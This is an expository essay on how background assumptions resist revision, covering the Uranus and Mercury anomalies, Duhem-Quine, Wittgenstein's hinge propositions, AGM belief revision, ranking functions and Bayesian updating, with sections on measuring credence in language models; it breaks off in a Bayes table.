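# How Strongly Background Assumptions Resist Revision in Language Models and in People

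## What makes a background assumption entrenched

A background assumption is a proposition that a reasoner takes for granted when interpreting evidence about something else. An astronomer, for example, relies on assumptions about optics to interpret what a telescope shows. A large language model (a program trained to predict text, like those behind ChatGPT) interprets a new document using much of what it learned in training. Such assumptions mostly go unnoticed until a prediction fails. The reasoner then has to give something up, which could be the assumption. An assumption is entrenched to the extent that the reasoner gives up other things first.

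The orbit of Uranus is the standard example. By 1821 the French astronomer Alexis Bouvard could not fit one orbit to all the observations, even after allowing for the pull of the other planets. According to MacTutor's *Mathematical discovery of planets*, he left it open whether the old observations were wrong or some unseen cause was acting on the planet. George Airy, the Astronomer Royal, suspected that the inverse-square law of gravity might fail over very large distances. John Couch Adams in Cambridge and Urbain Le Verrier in Paris kept the law and doubted that all the planets were known. To separate the two explanations, Airy asked Adams in November 1845 whether a new planet would also account for the errors in Uranus's distance from the Sun. Adams did not answer. Le Verrier later did, and Airy was persuaded. On 23 September 1846 Johann Galle in Berlin searched where Le Verrier had told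 him to look and found Neptune in under half an hour.

Le Verrier then tried the same move on Mercury, whose closest point to the Sun was shifting faster than Newton's theory predicted, by about 41 seconds of arc per century on an 1898 estimate. He proposed a planet called Vulcan inside Mercury's orbit, but nobody could find it. Gillies (1995), in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*, remarks that adjusting some side assumption would have seemed the reasonable response to so small a discrepancy. General relativity eventually explained the discrepancy, but it replaced Newton's theory altogether.

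The logic is the same in both cases. Let T be Newton's laws of motion and law of gravity, and let A be the other assumptions the calculation needs: that only gravity acts on the planets, that the Sun is far more massive than they are, and that there are seven of them. Let O be the predicted orbit.

If T and A, then O.
Not O.
Therefore, not both T and A.

The members of A are auxiliary hypotheses, the additional assumptions the theory needs to yield a prediction. The argument is valid, but it doesn't establish whether T or some part of A is false.

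In the 1900s, the French physicist Pierre Duhem concluded in *Physical Theory and Experiment* that a physicist can only test a whole group of hypotheses, so a failed prediction shows that the group contains an error but not where it is. One of his examples is an experiment by Otto Wiener, who set out to refute a claim about the direction in which polarised light vibrates. The claim implied a pattern of light and dark bands, which did not appear. But Wiener had also assumed that the average kinetic energy of the vibration measures the intensity of the light, and Henri Poincaré showed that anyone who gave up this assumption could keep the original claim. Duhem thought that scientists settle such choices by "good sense", a judgement that logic cannot supply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* suggests that this offers little reassurance, since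 the strategy of positing an unseen planet led astronomers both to Neptune and to Vulcan, which does not exist.

The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine made the group much larger. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), he argued that the whole of science, including mathematics and logic, is tested against experience together. Gillies objects that this goes too far. Adams and Le Verrier needed many assumptions to compute an orbit, but not the assumption that bees make honey from nectar. He would reserve the name "Duhem-Quine thesis" for a compromise in which high-level claims in any field can be tested only in groups, but the groups are limited in practice and good sense often rules out clinging to a particular member. Even this compromise raises the question of entrenchment, because if the evidence does not determine which belief to give up, something about the beliefs or the believer must.

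### The web and the hinge

Quine pictured a person's beliefs as a fabric that touches experience only at its edges, an image now known as the web of belief. Claims such as "there are brick houses on Elm Street" are near the edge, while theoretical physics and logic are near the middle. Someone who walks down Elm Street and sees only timber houses drops the claim about brick houses and a few related ones. Yet any belief in the web can be either revised or kept. Quine mentions proposals to simplify quantum mechanics by giving up the law of excluded middle (the principle that either a statement or its negation is true), and a person could keep believing in the brick houses by pleading hallucination. Beliefs near the middle usually survive because people prefer to disturb the whole web as little as they can.

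For Quine, a statement's nearness to the edge reflects only how likely people are, in practice, to choose it for revision, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the same reading. This definition makes "central beliefs go last" true by definition, so no experiment on people or models could test it. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) instead define centrality structurally, as the number of other beliefs, inferences and trusted sources that would need revising if the belief turned out to be false. An experiment can test whether reasoners protect beliefs that are central in this sense.

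Ludwig Wittgenstein had arrived at a different view in the notes published as *On Certainty*. *Hinge Propositions and the Serenity Prayer* (Wright, 2004) recounts that he wrote them in the last eighteen months of his life, after discussing with Norman Malcolm two papers in which G. E. Moore defended common sense. Wittgenstein suggested that doubt and inquiry depend on some propositions staying exempt from doubt, as a door depends on its hinges. A hinge proposition, such as "I have hands", is not open to testing at all, which distinguishes it from a belief that is merely very well confirmed. Wittgenstein asked whether a telephone call to New York strengthened his conviction that the earth exists. The call could hardly have gone through if the earth didn't exist, yet nobody would treat it as a test of whether it does.

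Philosophers disagree about what a hinge is. In *Wittgenstein on Knowledge and Certainty*, Moyal-Sharrock argues that hinges work like rules of grammar and are neither true nor false, so they are not propositions. Pritchard, in the same book, does not accept this view.

For Quine, beliefs about arithmetic and beliefs about the houses on Elm Street differ only in how entrenched they are, and evidence bears on both, however indirectly. On the hinge view they differ in kind, because a hinge helps to fix what counts as evidence. The two views are closer than they sound, since hinges can change. One of Wittgenstein's examples was that nobody has ever been on the Moon, which was about as certain as any belief in 1950 and false by 1969. A chapter titled *Ludwig Wittgenstein* reads his notes as a struggle towards views much like Quine's.

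The two pictures still lead to different predictions. A belief at the centre of Quine's web should weaken as contrary evidence accumulates and a workable rival appears, whereas a hinge should not respond to evidence at all for as long as it remains a hinge. Moyal-Sharrock and Pritchard note that people acquire many of their hinges through upbringing or repeated exposure, without reasoning. Presumably people lose them in similar ways. Sokol and colleagues place hinges at the far end of a scale of centrality, as beliefs on which so much depends that they help determine what counts as evidence for other beliefs.

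### Four properties that come apart

A belief such as "2 + 2 = 4" scores high on everything that might be meant by "firmly held", which makes it a poor example for telling these properties apart:

- Credence is degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1.
- Centrality is how many other beliefs would have to change if this one went.
- Evidential weight is how many new observations the belief is worth when the reasoner combines old evidence with new.
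- Entrenchment is how reluctantly the reasoner gives the belief up, relative to other beliefs, when something has to go.

How confident someone is in a belief (its credence) can differ from how much else depends on it (its centrality). Someone may be 99% sure of the phone number of a childhood home. If an old letter shows two digits the other way round, that person corrects the number and hardly anything else changes, so the belief had high credence and centrality close to zero. A detective may be only 70% confident in the working assumption that a victim died before midnight, even though every alibi in the case depends on it.

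Coin tosses illustrate evidential weight. Suppose a belief about how often a coin lands heads has an average value of m and carries the weight of n observations. After N new tosses with k heads, the updated value is (nm + k) / (n + N). Consider an untested coin, with m = 0.5 and n = 2, and a coin already tossed 1,000 times, with half the tosses landing heads. The initial credence that the next toss will land heads is 0.5 for both. Ten heads in a row move the estimate for the untested coin to 11/12, or about 0.92, but move the estimate for the other coin only to 510/1,010, or about 0.505.

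*Are language models rational?* (Hofweber, Hase and colleagues, 2024) claims that a higher credence makes a belief harder to give up, whether against new evidence or in conflict with beliefs of lower credence. That is a reasonable default, but the coins have equal credences and very different resistance to evidence, so credence cannot be the whole explanation. Entrenchment is also comparative, and logicians formalise it as an ordering of beliefs. Airy and Adams may both have been nearly certain of the inverse-square law at ordinary distances, but they differed over whether to give up the law or the known list of planets when the two clashed. Bayes' rule can quantify that choice.

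Some papers on language models use "belief entrenchment" to mean a drift towards whatever view the reasoner currently holds, regardless of the evidence. That is a different phenomenon, better called self-reinforcing updating. A rational reasoner with a credence of 0.6 can expect further thought to change that credence, but not to raise it on average. If it predictably rises, the reasoning is faulty. Entrenchment involves no such fault. A scientist whose belief rests on a thousand observations will be slow to drop it, but need not drift further towards it. A model might drift towards its last answer and still abandon that answer at the first contrary fact.

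### Attributing a belief to a language model

Sokol and colleagues treat a model as believing a proposition if it presents the proposition as true, offers reasons for it and draws inferences from it. This criterion does not settle whether the model has inner experience or how to measure the strength of its belief.

The simplest method is to ask, either for a yes or no or for a probability. The drawback is that a single answer may depend on the wording of the question, and that a model may have reasons to avoid a straight reply. Hofweber and colleagues go one level down, to the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). They pose the question "Is it the case that p?" and add up the probability of every way of assenting, such as "yes" or "sure", to get as(p). They do the same for every way of dissenting to get ds(p). The model's credence in p is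 then

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)).

If a model gives assent a probability of 0.60, dissent 0.15 and evasive replies the remaining 0.25, its credence is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15) = 0.8. Counting only "yes" and "no" may be close enough in practice, though how close has to be tested for each model. The sum excludes replies like "I am quite sure that p", because whether a model's expressions of confidence match its credence should be tested separately.

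A third approach is to look at what the model does. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave nine models 500 cases in each of three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in transcripts of the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They asked 16 questions about each case, some calling for a probability and most for a decision. They then supposed that a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 answers, estimated it from some of them and tried to predict the others. For a decision between acting and not acting, their equation was

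log-odds of acting = α + β × log-odds of z,

with β positive, so that a stronger belief always makes the matching action more likely. For highly capable models the predictions ranked cases correctly roughly 80 to 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Weaker models did much worse. They were also more sensitive to framing, and often wanted more confidence before acting when the same choice came as a bet. For the best models, one stated probability carried over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together, so simply asking them works rather well.

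That is good evidence that "credence" describes something real in the behaviour of strong models, at least for yes-or-no questions of this kind. It is not evidence about entrenchment, which a researcher can test only by creating a conflict between beliefs and seeing which one is dropped.

Researchers can also look inside the model with a probe, a small classifier that they train on the model's internal activations to pick out, for instance, the statements that the model represents as true. In principle, a probe could expose a model whose outputs contradict what it represents as true. The token method cannot do this, and Hofweber and colleagues say that it covers only "revealed" belief and fails for a model that lies. But a probe may find information in the activations that doesn't affect the model's behavior. Smolin and Wilder leave open whether belief requires any particular kind of internal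 state.

### Which system holds the belief

With a language model, it is not obvious what has the beliefs. It could be the trained model, meaning the fixed numerical weights that training produces, or one conversation, meaning those weights plus the text so far. Some philosophers favour a persona, a character the model plays that can recur across conversations.

Smolin and Wilder measured how far conversations with the same weights agree. They had two models write five separate lines of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each. About half of the variation in the answers was due to which line of reasoning preceded them. Answers given after one line of reasoning still helped predict decisions made after another, though usually less well than answers given after the same one. So the conversations have much in common, but a model forms some of its beliefs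 about a case only as it reasons. The experiment did not compare personas.

A test of entrenchment measures different things depending on whether we treat the believer as the chatbot in a single conversation or as the trained model. A user may easily argue a chatbot out of a claim, but the weights don't change, so the next conversation starts from the old view unless a memory feature carries the text over.

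It helps to distinguish beliefs that a model learned in training from claims in its prompt. Training stores a belief in the weights, and changing it takes further training or a direct edit to the weights. A claim in the prompt influences the model only while the text remains in the context, and the model may repeat the claim without believing it. A model that agrees that Barcelona is the capital of Spain might have changed its belief, or it might be going along with the user, following an instruction or reasoning from a supposition. Sokol and colleagues list these alternatives as possible explanations of their own results, even though their prompts discouraged the models from accepting claims only hypothetically.

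There is also a dispute over whether a model ought to be coherent at all. Hofweber and colleagues argue that a model has no obligation to be coherent just after pretraining, the first stage of training, because it has only been trained to predict a huge body of text, and that text contains contradictions. In their view, finetuning for truthfulness changes this because it makes truth the new standard of correctness for the model's internal states, and contradictory beliefs cannot all be true. They concede that this argument is weakened by the use of human raters, who reward what they believe to be true and are sometimes wrong.

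The argument about credences relies on a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce. Suppose a model has credence 0.7 in p and 0.6 in not-p. These are incoherent because they sum to 1.3 rather than 1. If we score credences by their squared distance from the truth, where lower is better, the model scores 0.45 if p is true and 0.65 if p is false. Credences of 0.55 in p and 0.45 in not-p would score better in both cases, at 0.405 and 0.605. The theorem shows that every incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative that scores better whatever the facts are, so a system that aims at truth has a reason to be coherent.

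Hofweber and colleagues do not extend this to change over time. They hold that Bayes' rule, as a norm for revising beliefs, does not yet apply to language models, because it is unclear what would count as evidence for a system without perception. This looks like the weakest step in the argument. They allow that people get evidence from what others tell them, and a report in a prompt might count as evidence in the same way. Airy accepted the new planet because of a letter, before anyone had knowingly seen it. Even if the norm did not apply to models, one could still ask whether their credences change as Bayes' rule prescribes.

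They also caution that when a finetuned model contradicts itself, it may be reasoning poorly or faithfully reproducing contradictions in its pretraining text. This problem is harder to solve, because distinguishing the two would require a model pretrained on text known to be consistent, and no one can check an entire pretraining corpus for consistency. They expect that researchers will need to generate consistent text artificially.

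## The logic of what to give up first

Gärdenfors (1992), in *Belief Revision*, describes a database with four entries: all European swans are white, the bird in the trap is a swan, the bird comes from Sweden, and Sweden is part of Europe. Together they imply that the bird is white, but it turns out to be black. As with Uranus, logic does not settle which entry to give up. Even someone who gives up the claim about swans must decide how much of it to keep. They could still hold that "all European swans except this one are white", or the weaker "all European swans except some Swedish ones are white".

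The standard theory of such choices is the AGM model, named after the initials of Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. Alchourrón and Makinson had studied changes in legal codes, and Gärdenfors had worked on conditional sentences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), the model and its offshoots are still the core of the field.

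AGM theory represents a reasoner's beliefs as a belief set K, a set of sentences closed under logical consequence. If Cn(X) stands for everything that follows from X, then K = Cn(K). K does not include degrees of belief. For any sentence, K contains the sentence, its negation, or neither. Nobody believes every consequence of their beliefs, so the philosopher Isaac Levi proposed reading K as the set of sentences that a reasoner is committed to believing.

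A belief set can change in three ways:

- Expansion adds a sentence p and removes nothing, so K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}).
- Contraction, written K ÷ p, removes p along with enough other beliefs that the rest no longer imply it. It adds nothing.
- Revision, written K ∗ p, adds p and removes whatever it must to keep the result consistent.

The Levi identity defines revision in terms of the other two:

K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

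To accept p, a reasoner first stops believing that p is false, a step called contraction, and then adds p. For example, someone who learns that a bird is not white gives up the belief that it is white and then adds the belief that it is not. The addition is mechanical, so the choices arise in the contraction.

AGM theory lays down eight postulates for revision. The first six are basic and the last two supplementary.

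| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K ∗ p = Cn(K ∗ p) | The result is again a belief set |
| Success | p ∈ K ∗ p | The reasoner accepts the new information |
| Inclusion | K ∗ p ⊆ K + p | Revision yields nothing beyond what p and the old beliefs imply |
| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K ∗ p = K + p | Without a conflict, the reasoner simply adds p |
| Consistency | K ∗ p is consistent if p is | Only a self-contradictory input leads to contradiction |
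| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, then K ∗ p = K ∗ q | Wording makes no difference |
| Superexpansion | K ∗ (p ∧ q) ⊆ (K ∗ p) + q | Learning "p and q" yields no more than revising by p and then adding q |
| Subexpansion | If ¬q ∉ K ∗ p, then (K ∗ p) + q ⊆ K ∗ (p ∧ q) | It also yields no less, if q is compatible with the result of revising by p |

Extensionality is already hard to satisfy for a language model whose answers change with the wording of a question. But the postulates do not determine which belief to give up in the swan case, since a reasoner can satisfy all eight whichever one it gives up. Choosing between them requires further information about the beliefs themselves.

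### An ordering of beliefs

Gärdenfors and Makinson supplied this in 1988 with an ordering they called epistemic entrenchment. The idea was that a reasoner should part first with the beliefs that are least useful in inquiry. A law of nature explains more than a single fact, so in general the fact should go first. Writing p ≤ q for "q is at least as entrenched as p" and p < q for "q is more entrenched than p", they required five things:

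1. Transitivity: if p ≤ q and q ≤ r, then p ≤ r.
2. Dominance: if p implies q, then p ≤ q.
3. Conjunctiveness: either p ≤ (p ∧ q) or q ≤ (p ∧ q).
4. Minimality: if K is consistent, the sentences outside K are exactly those at the bottom of the ordering.
5. Maximality: only logical truths are at the top.

Lindström and Rabinowicz (1991), in *Epistemic Entrenchment with Incomparabilities and Relational Belief Revision*, explain the reasoning behind dominance. If p implies q, nobody can give up q and consistently keep p, so it would make no sense to be more determined to keep p. Conjunctiveness reflects the fact that giving up "p and q" means giving up at least one of the two. Together with dominance, it makes a conjunction exactly as entrenched as its less entrenched member. (Probabilities do not behave this way, because a conjunction can be less probable than either part.)

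The ordering determines a contraction by the following rule:

q ∈ K ÷ p if and only if q ∈ K and either p < (p ∨ q) or p is a logical truth.

So q survives the removal of p if "p or q" is more entrenched than p. A picture from Adam Grove makes this condition easier to understand. He arranged possible situations in spheres around those that fit the reasoner's current beliefs, with more far-fetched situations further out. A belief is more entrenched the further out the nearest situation in which it is false. "p or q" is false only where both p and q are false. If it is more entrenched than p, the nearest situations where p is false are closer than any where both are false. q is therefore true in all of those nearest situations, and giving up p is no reason to give up q.

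Suppose an astronomer in the 1840s believes that Newton's law holds (N), that there are only seven planets (S), and that Uranus follows its predicted orbit (O). The numbers below are invented, and for now only their order matters.

| Situation | N | S | O | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything is as the astronomer believes | true | true | true | 0 |
| A further planet, too small or remote to disturb Uranus | true | false | true | 1 |
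| A further planet that disturbs Uranus | true | false | false | 2 |
| Newton's law fails, but not noticeably at Uranus | false | true | true | 3 |
| Newton's law fails and Uranus strays | false | true | false | 4 |
| Newton's law fails and there is a further planet | false | false | either | 6 |
| The calculation is wrong | true | true | false | 10 |

The nearest situation in which S is false is at distance 1. The distance is 2 for O and 3 for N, so S < O < N, and "no further planet" ranks below Newton's law.

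Now Uranus strays from its predicted orbit. By the Levi identity, the astronomer first contracts by O, then adds "not O". O is false at distance 2, where a further planet disturbs Uranus. "O or N" is false only where Uranus strays and Newton's law fails, which happens no nearer than distance 4, so it is more entrenched than O and the astronomer keeps N. "O or S" is already false at distance 2, so it is no more entrenched than O and the astronomer gives up S. The astronomer also keeps the conditional "if N and S, then O", because it is false only if the calculation is wrong, at distance 10. Together, N, this conditional and "not O" imply "not S". The astronomer then believes in an eighth planet that nobody has seen, much as Le Verrier did in the summer of 1846.

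S's rank below N does not explain why S was given up. Suppose a second astronomer finds a failure of Newton's law at great distances more plausible than an unseen planet big enough to disturb Uranus. This swaps the 2 and the 4 in the table. S still has a distance of 1, because a small, remote planet is as easy to imagine as before, and N now has a distance of 2, so S still ranks below N. But the nearest situation in which Uranus strays is now one where Newton's law fails, so this astronomer keeps the seven planets and gives up the law, an option Airy took seriously.

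Rott, in *Two Dogmas of Belief Revision*, proves that one can find an example of this kind of reversal whenever the new claim contradicts a belief that is not among the least entrenched and the reasoner keeps anything beyond the claim's own consequences. He concludes that the popular maxim "give up the least entrenched belief" is wrong when applied to a pair of beliefs that together clash with the evidence. If the reasoner learns only that N and S are not both true, the reversal cannot happen, and both astronomers give up S. An experimenter who wants to know which of two beliefs is more entrenched should therefore present only the information that the two are not both true, and not some further fact that they jointly rule out.

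### Refusing the evidence

Both astronomers accept that Uranus strays, because the success postulate in AGM theory requires a reasoner to accept new information. Entrenchment only determines which old belief the reasoner gives up. Once "Uranus strays" is the input, the calculation does not take into account Bouvard's suspicion that the old observations were wrong.

AGM theory can accommodate doubt about new evidence if the input is a weaker sentence, such as "the records show Uranus straying". The accuracy of the records is then one more old belief, with its own place in the ordering. If a language model dismisses a report that contradicts one of its beliefs, it violates the success postulate, which requires accepting the input, if the input was the content of the report, but not if the input was only that the report exists. Experimenters have to specify which input they mean before their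 results can bear on AGM theory.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls success, the requirement that a reasoner accept any new claim, the most controversial of the basic postulates for revision. A reasoner who obeys it and hears a self-contradictory claim ends up believing every sentence in the language. Real reasoners also find some consistent claims so implausible that nothing could persuade them.

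Logicians call theories that drop the postulate "non-prioritised", because new information no longer automatically takes priority over old. Makinson's version, screened revision, protects a set of core beliefs. If the input is consistent with the core, the reasoner revises by it and keeps the core intact. Otherwise nothing changes. *Credibility Limited Revision* (Hansson, Fermé and colleagues, 2001) generalises this to any reasoner who has a set of credible sentences, revises as usual by those, and ignores the rest. It also shows that an entrenchment ordering can produce refusal if we drop maximality, the requirement that only logical truths be at the top. Other beliefs may then be at the top too, and the reasoner rejects any input that contradicts one of them. These beliefs are a fair formal picture of hinge propositions. A theorem connects Hansson's and Makinson's constructions by showing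 that, under modest conditions, a reasoner with a protected core behaves exactly like one who never counts certain possible situations as credible, so no pattern of revisions could tell the two apart.

Rejecting an input whole can waste information. Hansson and colleagues imagine someone who hears that Australia has both a living dinosaur and a living tree of a species from the time of the dinosaurs. The person rejects the combined claim because of the dinosaur, and so learns nothing about the tree, even though that part was believable. This breaks the subexpansion postulate. Another variant, selective revision, lets the person accept only the claim about the tree.

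Semi-revision is less rigid than protecting a core of beliefs. The reasoner adds the new sentence to the old ones, even if it contradicts them, and then restores consistency by discarding whatever has the least value, which may be the new sentence itself. The reasoner judges new evidence and old beliefs by the same standard, so it may accept a well-supported observation where it would reject a rumour.

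### Numbers for repeated surprises

An AGM revision starts with a belief set and an ordering but returns only a belief set. It doesn't specify how entrenched the remaining beliefs now are, so it doesn't determine how to revise them the next time new information contradicts them. In the 1980s the German philosopher Wolfgang Spohn solved this problem with ranking functions, which replace the ordering with whole numbers.

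A ranking function gives each possible situation a number that measures how far-fetched it is, with at least one situation at 0. A claim's rank is the lowest number given to any situation in which it is true. A reasoner believes p if "not p" has a rank above 0, and that rank measures how firmly the reasoner believes p. The distances in the Uranus table form a ranking function, in which the first astronomer believes S with firmness 1, O with firmness 2 and N with firmness 3.

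Learning p now also requires a number f, which is how firmly the reasoner will believe p. The reasoner shifts the situations where p is true down until the lowest is at 0, and shifts the others until their lowest is at f. The gaps within each group stay the same.

Suppose the first astronomer learns with firmness 3 that Uranus strays. The possibility of a disturbing planet moves from 2 to 0, and the possibility that Uranus strays and Newton's law fails moves from 4 to 2. The original picture, in which everything was in order, rises from 0 to 3. The astronomer believes in a new planet, as before, but the firmness of Newton's law has dropped from 3 to 2, which the AGM belief set cannot represent.

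Then an exhaustive search convinces the astronomer that there is no further planet, as eventually happened with Vulcan. Among the situations with no further planet, the one where Newton's law fails now ranks lowest, at 2, so the astronomer gives up the law. If the astronomer had learned with a firmness of only 1 that Uranus strays, the original picture would have risen no higher than 1. It would now rank lowest, and the astronomer would trust the predicted orbit again and conclude that the observations were wrong. The astronomer's beliefs after the first surprise are the same in both cases, but after the second they are opposite.

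In another version of the rule, the number measures the force of the evidence instead of the firmness of the resulting belief. A report with a force of 1 against the predicted orbit would lower the firmness of O from 2 to 1, and the astronomer would still believe O. A second report of the same force would lower it to 0, and the astronomer would suspend judgment. This version does not need the success postulate or a protected core, since evidence that fails to overturn a belief still weakens it.

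An obvious worry is how to assign the ranks. In his survey of the theory, Spohn says he picks the ranks in his example arbitrarily, though plausibly, and would have to do the same with subjective probabilities. He treats measuring ranks as a separate problem.

### Recovery and belief bases

Contraction has its own postulates, and logicians have argued most about one of them. Recovery requires that removing a belief and then putting it back restores everything that went with it:

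K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p

Recovery is supposed to keep contraction from removing too much, and sometimes it looks right. Someone who stops believing that there is a dollar in her pocket, and then finds it there, seems to regain all her original beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a case where recovery looks wrong. A reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then discovers that the book is a novel and stops believing that Cleopatra had a child at all. Later a reliable source reports that she did have a child. Recovery then requires the reader to believe again that she had both a son and a daughter, even though the only source for that was the novel.

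The entrenchment rule produces this result because it keeps a conditional belief. Let p be "Cleopatra had a child" and q be "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son". "p or q" is a logical truth, so it is always more entrenched than p, and the rule always keeps q when p is given up. Learning later that Cleopatra had a child would then restore the belief that she had a son, even though the book behind that belief has been discredited.

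This does little harm to the theory's account of revision. As Rott points out, recovery has no effect when contraction is only the first step of the Levi identity. It would take effect if the reasoner put back the belief just removed, but revision adds that belief's negation instead. The problem arises only when a reasoner loses the grounds for a belief without learning that it is false. No good repair is known for belief sets in those cases. The best candidate is severe withdrawal, which, when p is given up, keeps q only if q is more entrenched than p. So if a scholar believes that her car is outside the house and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*, there is at least one of these beliefs that she cannot give up without also giving up the other.

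A different response is to distinguish beliefs that the reasoner holds independently from beliefs derived from them. The independent beliefs form a belief base, which is a set of sentences, usually finite. The reasoner loses a derived belief when it loses its support in the base. If the base contains "Cleopatra had a son" and "Cleopatra had a daughter", giving up "Cleopatra had a child" removes both, and adding "Cleopatra had a child" again later does not restore either.

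Reasoners with the same belief set can also have different bases, and so revise their beliefs differently. Suppose Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe's belief about Smith doesn't depend on his belief about the party, while Bob infers his from the belief that she will vote for the subsidy if and only if her party supports it. When they learn that the party will oppose the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it and Bob now expects her not to.

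Defenders of belief sets reply that giving Abe and Bob different entrenchment orderings can represent the difference, and Gärdenfors argues that this also recovers much of the computational advantage of bases. This reply seems weaker for reasoners who contradict themselves. Classical logic allows only one inconsistent belief set, which contains every sentence, so anyone with contradictory beliefs would believe everything. Because many bases can be inconsistent without containing every sentence, they are the more natural way to describe a person or a language model with a few contradictions among otherwise sensible beliefs.

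### Beliefs that nobody has ranked

The five conditions imply that any two beliefs are comparable. By conjunctiveness, either p ≤ (p ∧ q) or q ≤ (p ∧ q). Since p ∧ q implies both p and q, dominance and transitivity give p ≤ q in the first case and q ≤ p in the second. An astronomer must therefore rank Newton's law against the claim that bees make honey from nectar, even if the two never conflict.

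Doyle (1991), in *Rational Belief Revision*, objected that the theory sets unnecessarily strong standards for a correct revision and assumes a great deal about the information available to guide it. Lindström and Rabinowicz show how much of the theory still holds without the assumption that any two beliefs can be compared. They weaken conjunctiveness so that some beliefs are incomparable, and the conjunction of two incomparable beliefs is less entrenched than either. As a result, one piece of evidence may permit several equally reasonable revisions. They compare their ordering to a family of complete orderings that agree only in part, much as some Bayesians represent an undecided person by a set of probability functions instead of one. This seems the right way to describe an astronomer who had not decided between a new planet and a new law.

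Allowing gaps in the ordering does not explain how a reasoner arrives at the rest of it. Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, note that the theory gives limited guidance on how to obtain an ordering from users, data or experts. They add that exact AGM revision is generally co-NP-complete, which in practice makes it infeasible for large sets of beliefs. The missing guidance matters less to a psychologist or someone testing a language model, because the experiment is meant to discover the ordering. Either can then use the five conditions to check whether the observed choices fit any ordering.

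### Whether the smallest change is the best one

The usual justification for AGM theory is that information is valuable, so a reasoner should change as little as possible. Rott argues that the theory does not embody this principle. One way to measure a change is to list the sentences on which the old and new belief sets differ, and to count one change as smaller than another if its list is contained in the other's. When the new information contradicts the old beliefs, no possible revision's list contains another's, so every revision counts as minimal. The eight AGM postulates even allow a reasoner in this situation to keep only the new sentence and its consequences. An astronomer who accepts that Uranus strays from its predicted orbit could also give up unrelated beliefs about bees without violating the postulates. Later logicians added postulates that protect beliefs irrelevant to the new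 information.

A reasoner can instead apply the principle to the ordering of situations. On learning p, the reasoner moves the most plausible situations in which p is true to the front and leaves the rest of the ordering alone. This policy, known as minimal or conservative revision, can discard earlier information that new information doesn't contradict. Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl gave the example of someone with no opinions who learns that Fred is a bird, then that he is red, and then that he is not a bird. Under minimal revision, the person no longer believes that Fred is red. Learning that he is red moved only situations in which he is a bird, and the person gave those up on learning that he is not a bird. Spohn's rule avoids this because learning that Fred is red shifts every situation in which he is red, whether or not he is a bird.

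*Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?* (Baccini, Christoff and colleagues, 2025) examines what a reasoner trying to find the truth loses by doing this. Its simplest example has three possible situations and two possible observations. For instance, a wood might contain only frogs, only owls or both, and a listener hears one call at a time but never learns that an animal is absent. A listener who rules out the situations that each call contradicts will get the right answer, provided that "only frogs" and "only owls" each start out more plausible than "both". After one call of each kind, "both" is the only situation left.

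Minimal revision fails from the same starting point. A frog call moves "only frogs" to the front. An owl call then moves "only owls" to the front, because the listener still ranks it above "both". If the wood contains both animals, the listener keeps switching between "only frogs" and "only owls" forever. Starting with "both" in front does not help, because if there are only frogs, no number of frog calls will move it from the front. No initial ordering lets minimal revision find the truth in all three cases, although the cruder method solves the problem easily.

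Baccini and colleagues also find that a reasoner who starts with all situations equally plausible can learn by minimal revision whenever some finite set of observations would conclusively identify each situation. This includes every problem with finitely many situations where the reasoner can observe absences as well as presences. So the failure in the wood depends on the one-sided evidence. When experiments find that people change more than necessary, those people may be learning better than they would by minimal revision.

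The guarantee also assumes that every observation is true. Suppose the wood contains frogs but no owls, and a listener who can now detect absences starts with no preference among the four combinations. The listener hears an owl by mistake, then wrongly detects an absence of frogs, then hears a frog, and from then on detects only an absence of owls. The later observations correct both errors, but the listener remains undecided about the frogs for ever. The listener has lost the one observation that settled the question, just as the person in the other example lost the colour of Fred. Ruling situations out does worse, because a single mistake permanently eliminates the true situation. A more drastic policy, lexicographic revision, moves every situation that fits the new information ahead of every situation that does not. It can recover from any finite number of errors, as long as later observations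 correct them.

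## How Bayes' rule divides blame among connected beliefs

In AGM theory, a reasoner needs an ordering of beliefs to choose which one to give up. A Bayesian reasoner instead starts with credences and calculates how far each should fall, without having to drop any belief outright. The same calculation can show whether someone who holds on to a belief against contrary evidence is being unreasonable, and quite often they are not.

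Write P(N) for a reasoner's credence in a claim N, and P(N | E) for the credence in N on the supposition that E is true. A Bayesian who learns E adopts P(N | E) as the new credence in N. Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds, which divide the credence that a claim is true by the credence that it is false:

P(N | E) / P(¬N | E) = [P(E | N) / P(E | ¬N)] × [P(N) / P(¬N)]

The last fraction is the old odds. The one before it is the likelihood ratio, the probability of E if N is true divided by its probability if N is false. A credence of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1. If E is half as probable when N is true as when N is false, the odds fall to 9.5 to 1, a credence of about 0.90.

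Let N be Newton's law, A the auxiliary hypothesis that there is no further planet, and E the anomaly, the report that Uranus has strayed from its predicted orbit. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an astronomer has a credence of 0.95 in N and 0.70 in A, and regards them as independent, so that learning whether one is true would not change the credence in the other. If N and A are both true, E has a probability of 0.01, to allow for the chance that the observations are wrong. Otherwise, E has a probability of 0.5.

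| Possibility | Credence before | Probability of the anomaly | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newton's law holds, no further planet | 0.665 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Newton's law holds, further planet | 0.285 | 0.5 | 0.82 |
| Newton's law fails, no further planet | 0.035 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Newton's law fails, further planet | 0.015 | 0.5 | 0.04 |

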